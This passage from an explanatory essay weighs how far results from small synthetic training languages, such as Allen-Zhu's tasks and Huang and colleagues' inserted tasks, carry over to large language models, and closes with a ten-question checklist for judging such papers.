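The best argument for small languages is that natural text mixes different skills together. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu describes architectures that quickly reach a low loss because they memorise well but do badly at reasoning. A researcher who looked only at the loss would choose the wrong architecture. He compares his tasks to the frictionless planes of physics, which remove disturbances so that a basic law becomes visible. The tasks also need much less compute. One run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, while training a model with 8 billion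 weights on a trillion tokens takes about 40,000.

The analogy is imperfect, however, because physicists can measure friction and add it back to their equations, while nobody has an equation that converts a learning time for separate, labelled skills into one for the overlapping skills of natural text. People may not even agree on how to divide reading into skills, so the frequency of a skill may not have a single correct value.

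After their original training, large models in everyday use also go through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Both can change what a model appears to know. Allen-Zhu cites evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning the model could already do, although long training can extend it. He also reports that a model trained only on flawless mathematical solutions didn't learn to correct errors during ordinary fine-tuning. If that is typical, the original training limits what later stages can achieve, and theories about it are still relevant to finished models. But a jump in a chatbot's benchmark scores may come from the later stages, so a theory of next-token training needs to be tested on models that haven't been through them.

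A good compromise is to put a small language inside natural text. Huang and colleagues did this by inserting rare, complex tasks into the training text of language models. The researcher then knows how often the skill appears and can change it, while the model has to learn the skill alongside everything else. If halving the frequency doubles the learning time in the small language alone but not in the mixture, something about natural text affects how the skill is learned, and the theory has to account for it.

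### A checklist for readers

Anyone judging a paper that generalises from a small language can ask these questions:

1. **What is the claim about large models?** One example can refute "networks never do this". It can't establish why large models do it.
2. **Could the result have come out differently?** If the rules of the language guarantee it, the network passed no test.
3. **Would another theory predict the same curve?** An exponent of one half could come from percolation or from the optimiser.
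4. **Which details did the researchers vary?** A result that survives changes in optimiser, vocabulary, network size and seed is more likely to carry over.
5. **Does the claim depend on exact numbers?** An order or a direction is a safer prediction than an exponent or a threshold.
6. **Did the large-scale check measure the same thing?** A low loss on English after training on brackets is not a test of learning order.
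7. **Did anyone intervene in the large model?** Two events that happen at the same time may share a cause without one producing the other.
8. **Could the large-scale check have failed?** If every model guesses at random, the prediction remains untested. Be suspicious if the researchers count agreement as success and blame every disagreement on noise.
9. **How did they choose the tasks and the threshold?** Look for results on tasks that the favoured model didn't help to select, and for a second definition of when a model has learned a skill.
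10. **Who repeated it?** A check by the group that made the prediction is useful, but a different group with different code may find mistakes that the first one missed.
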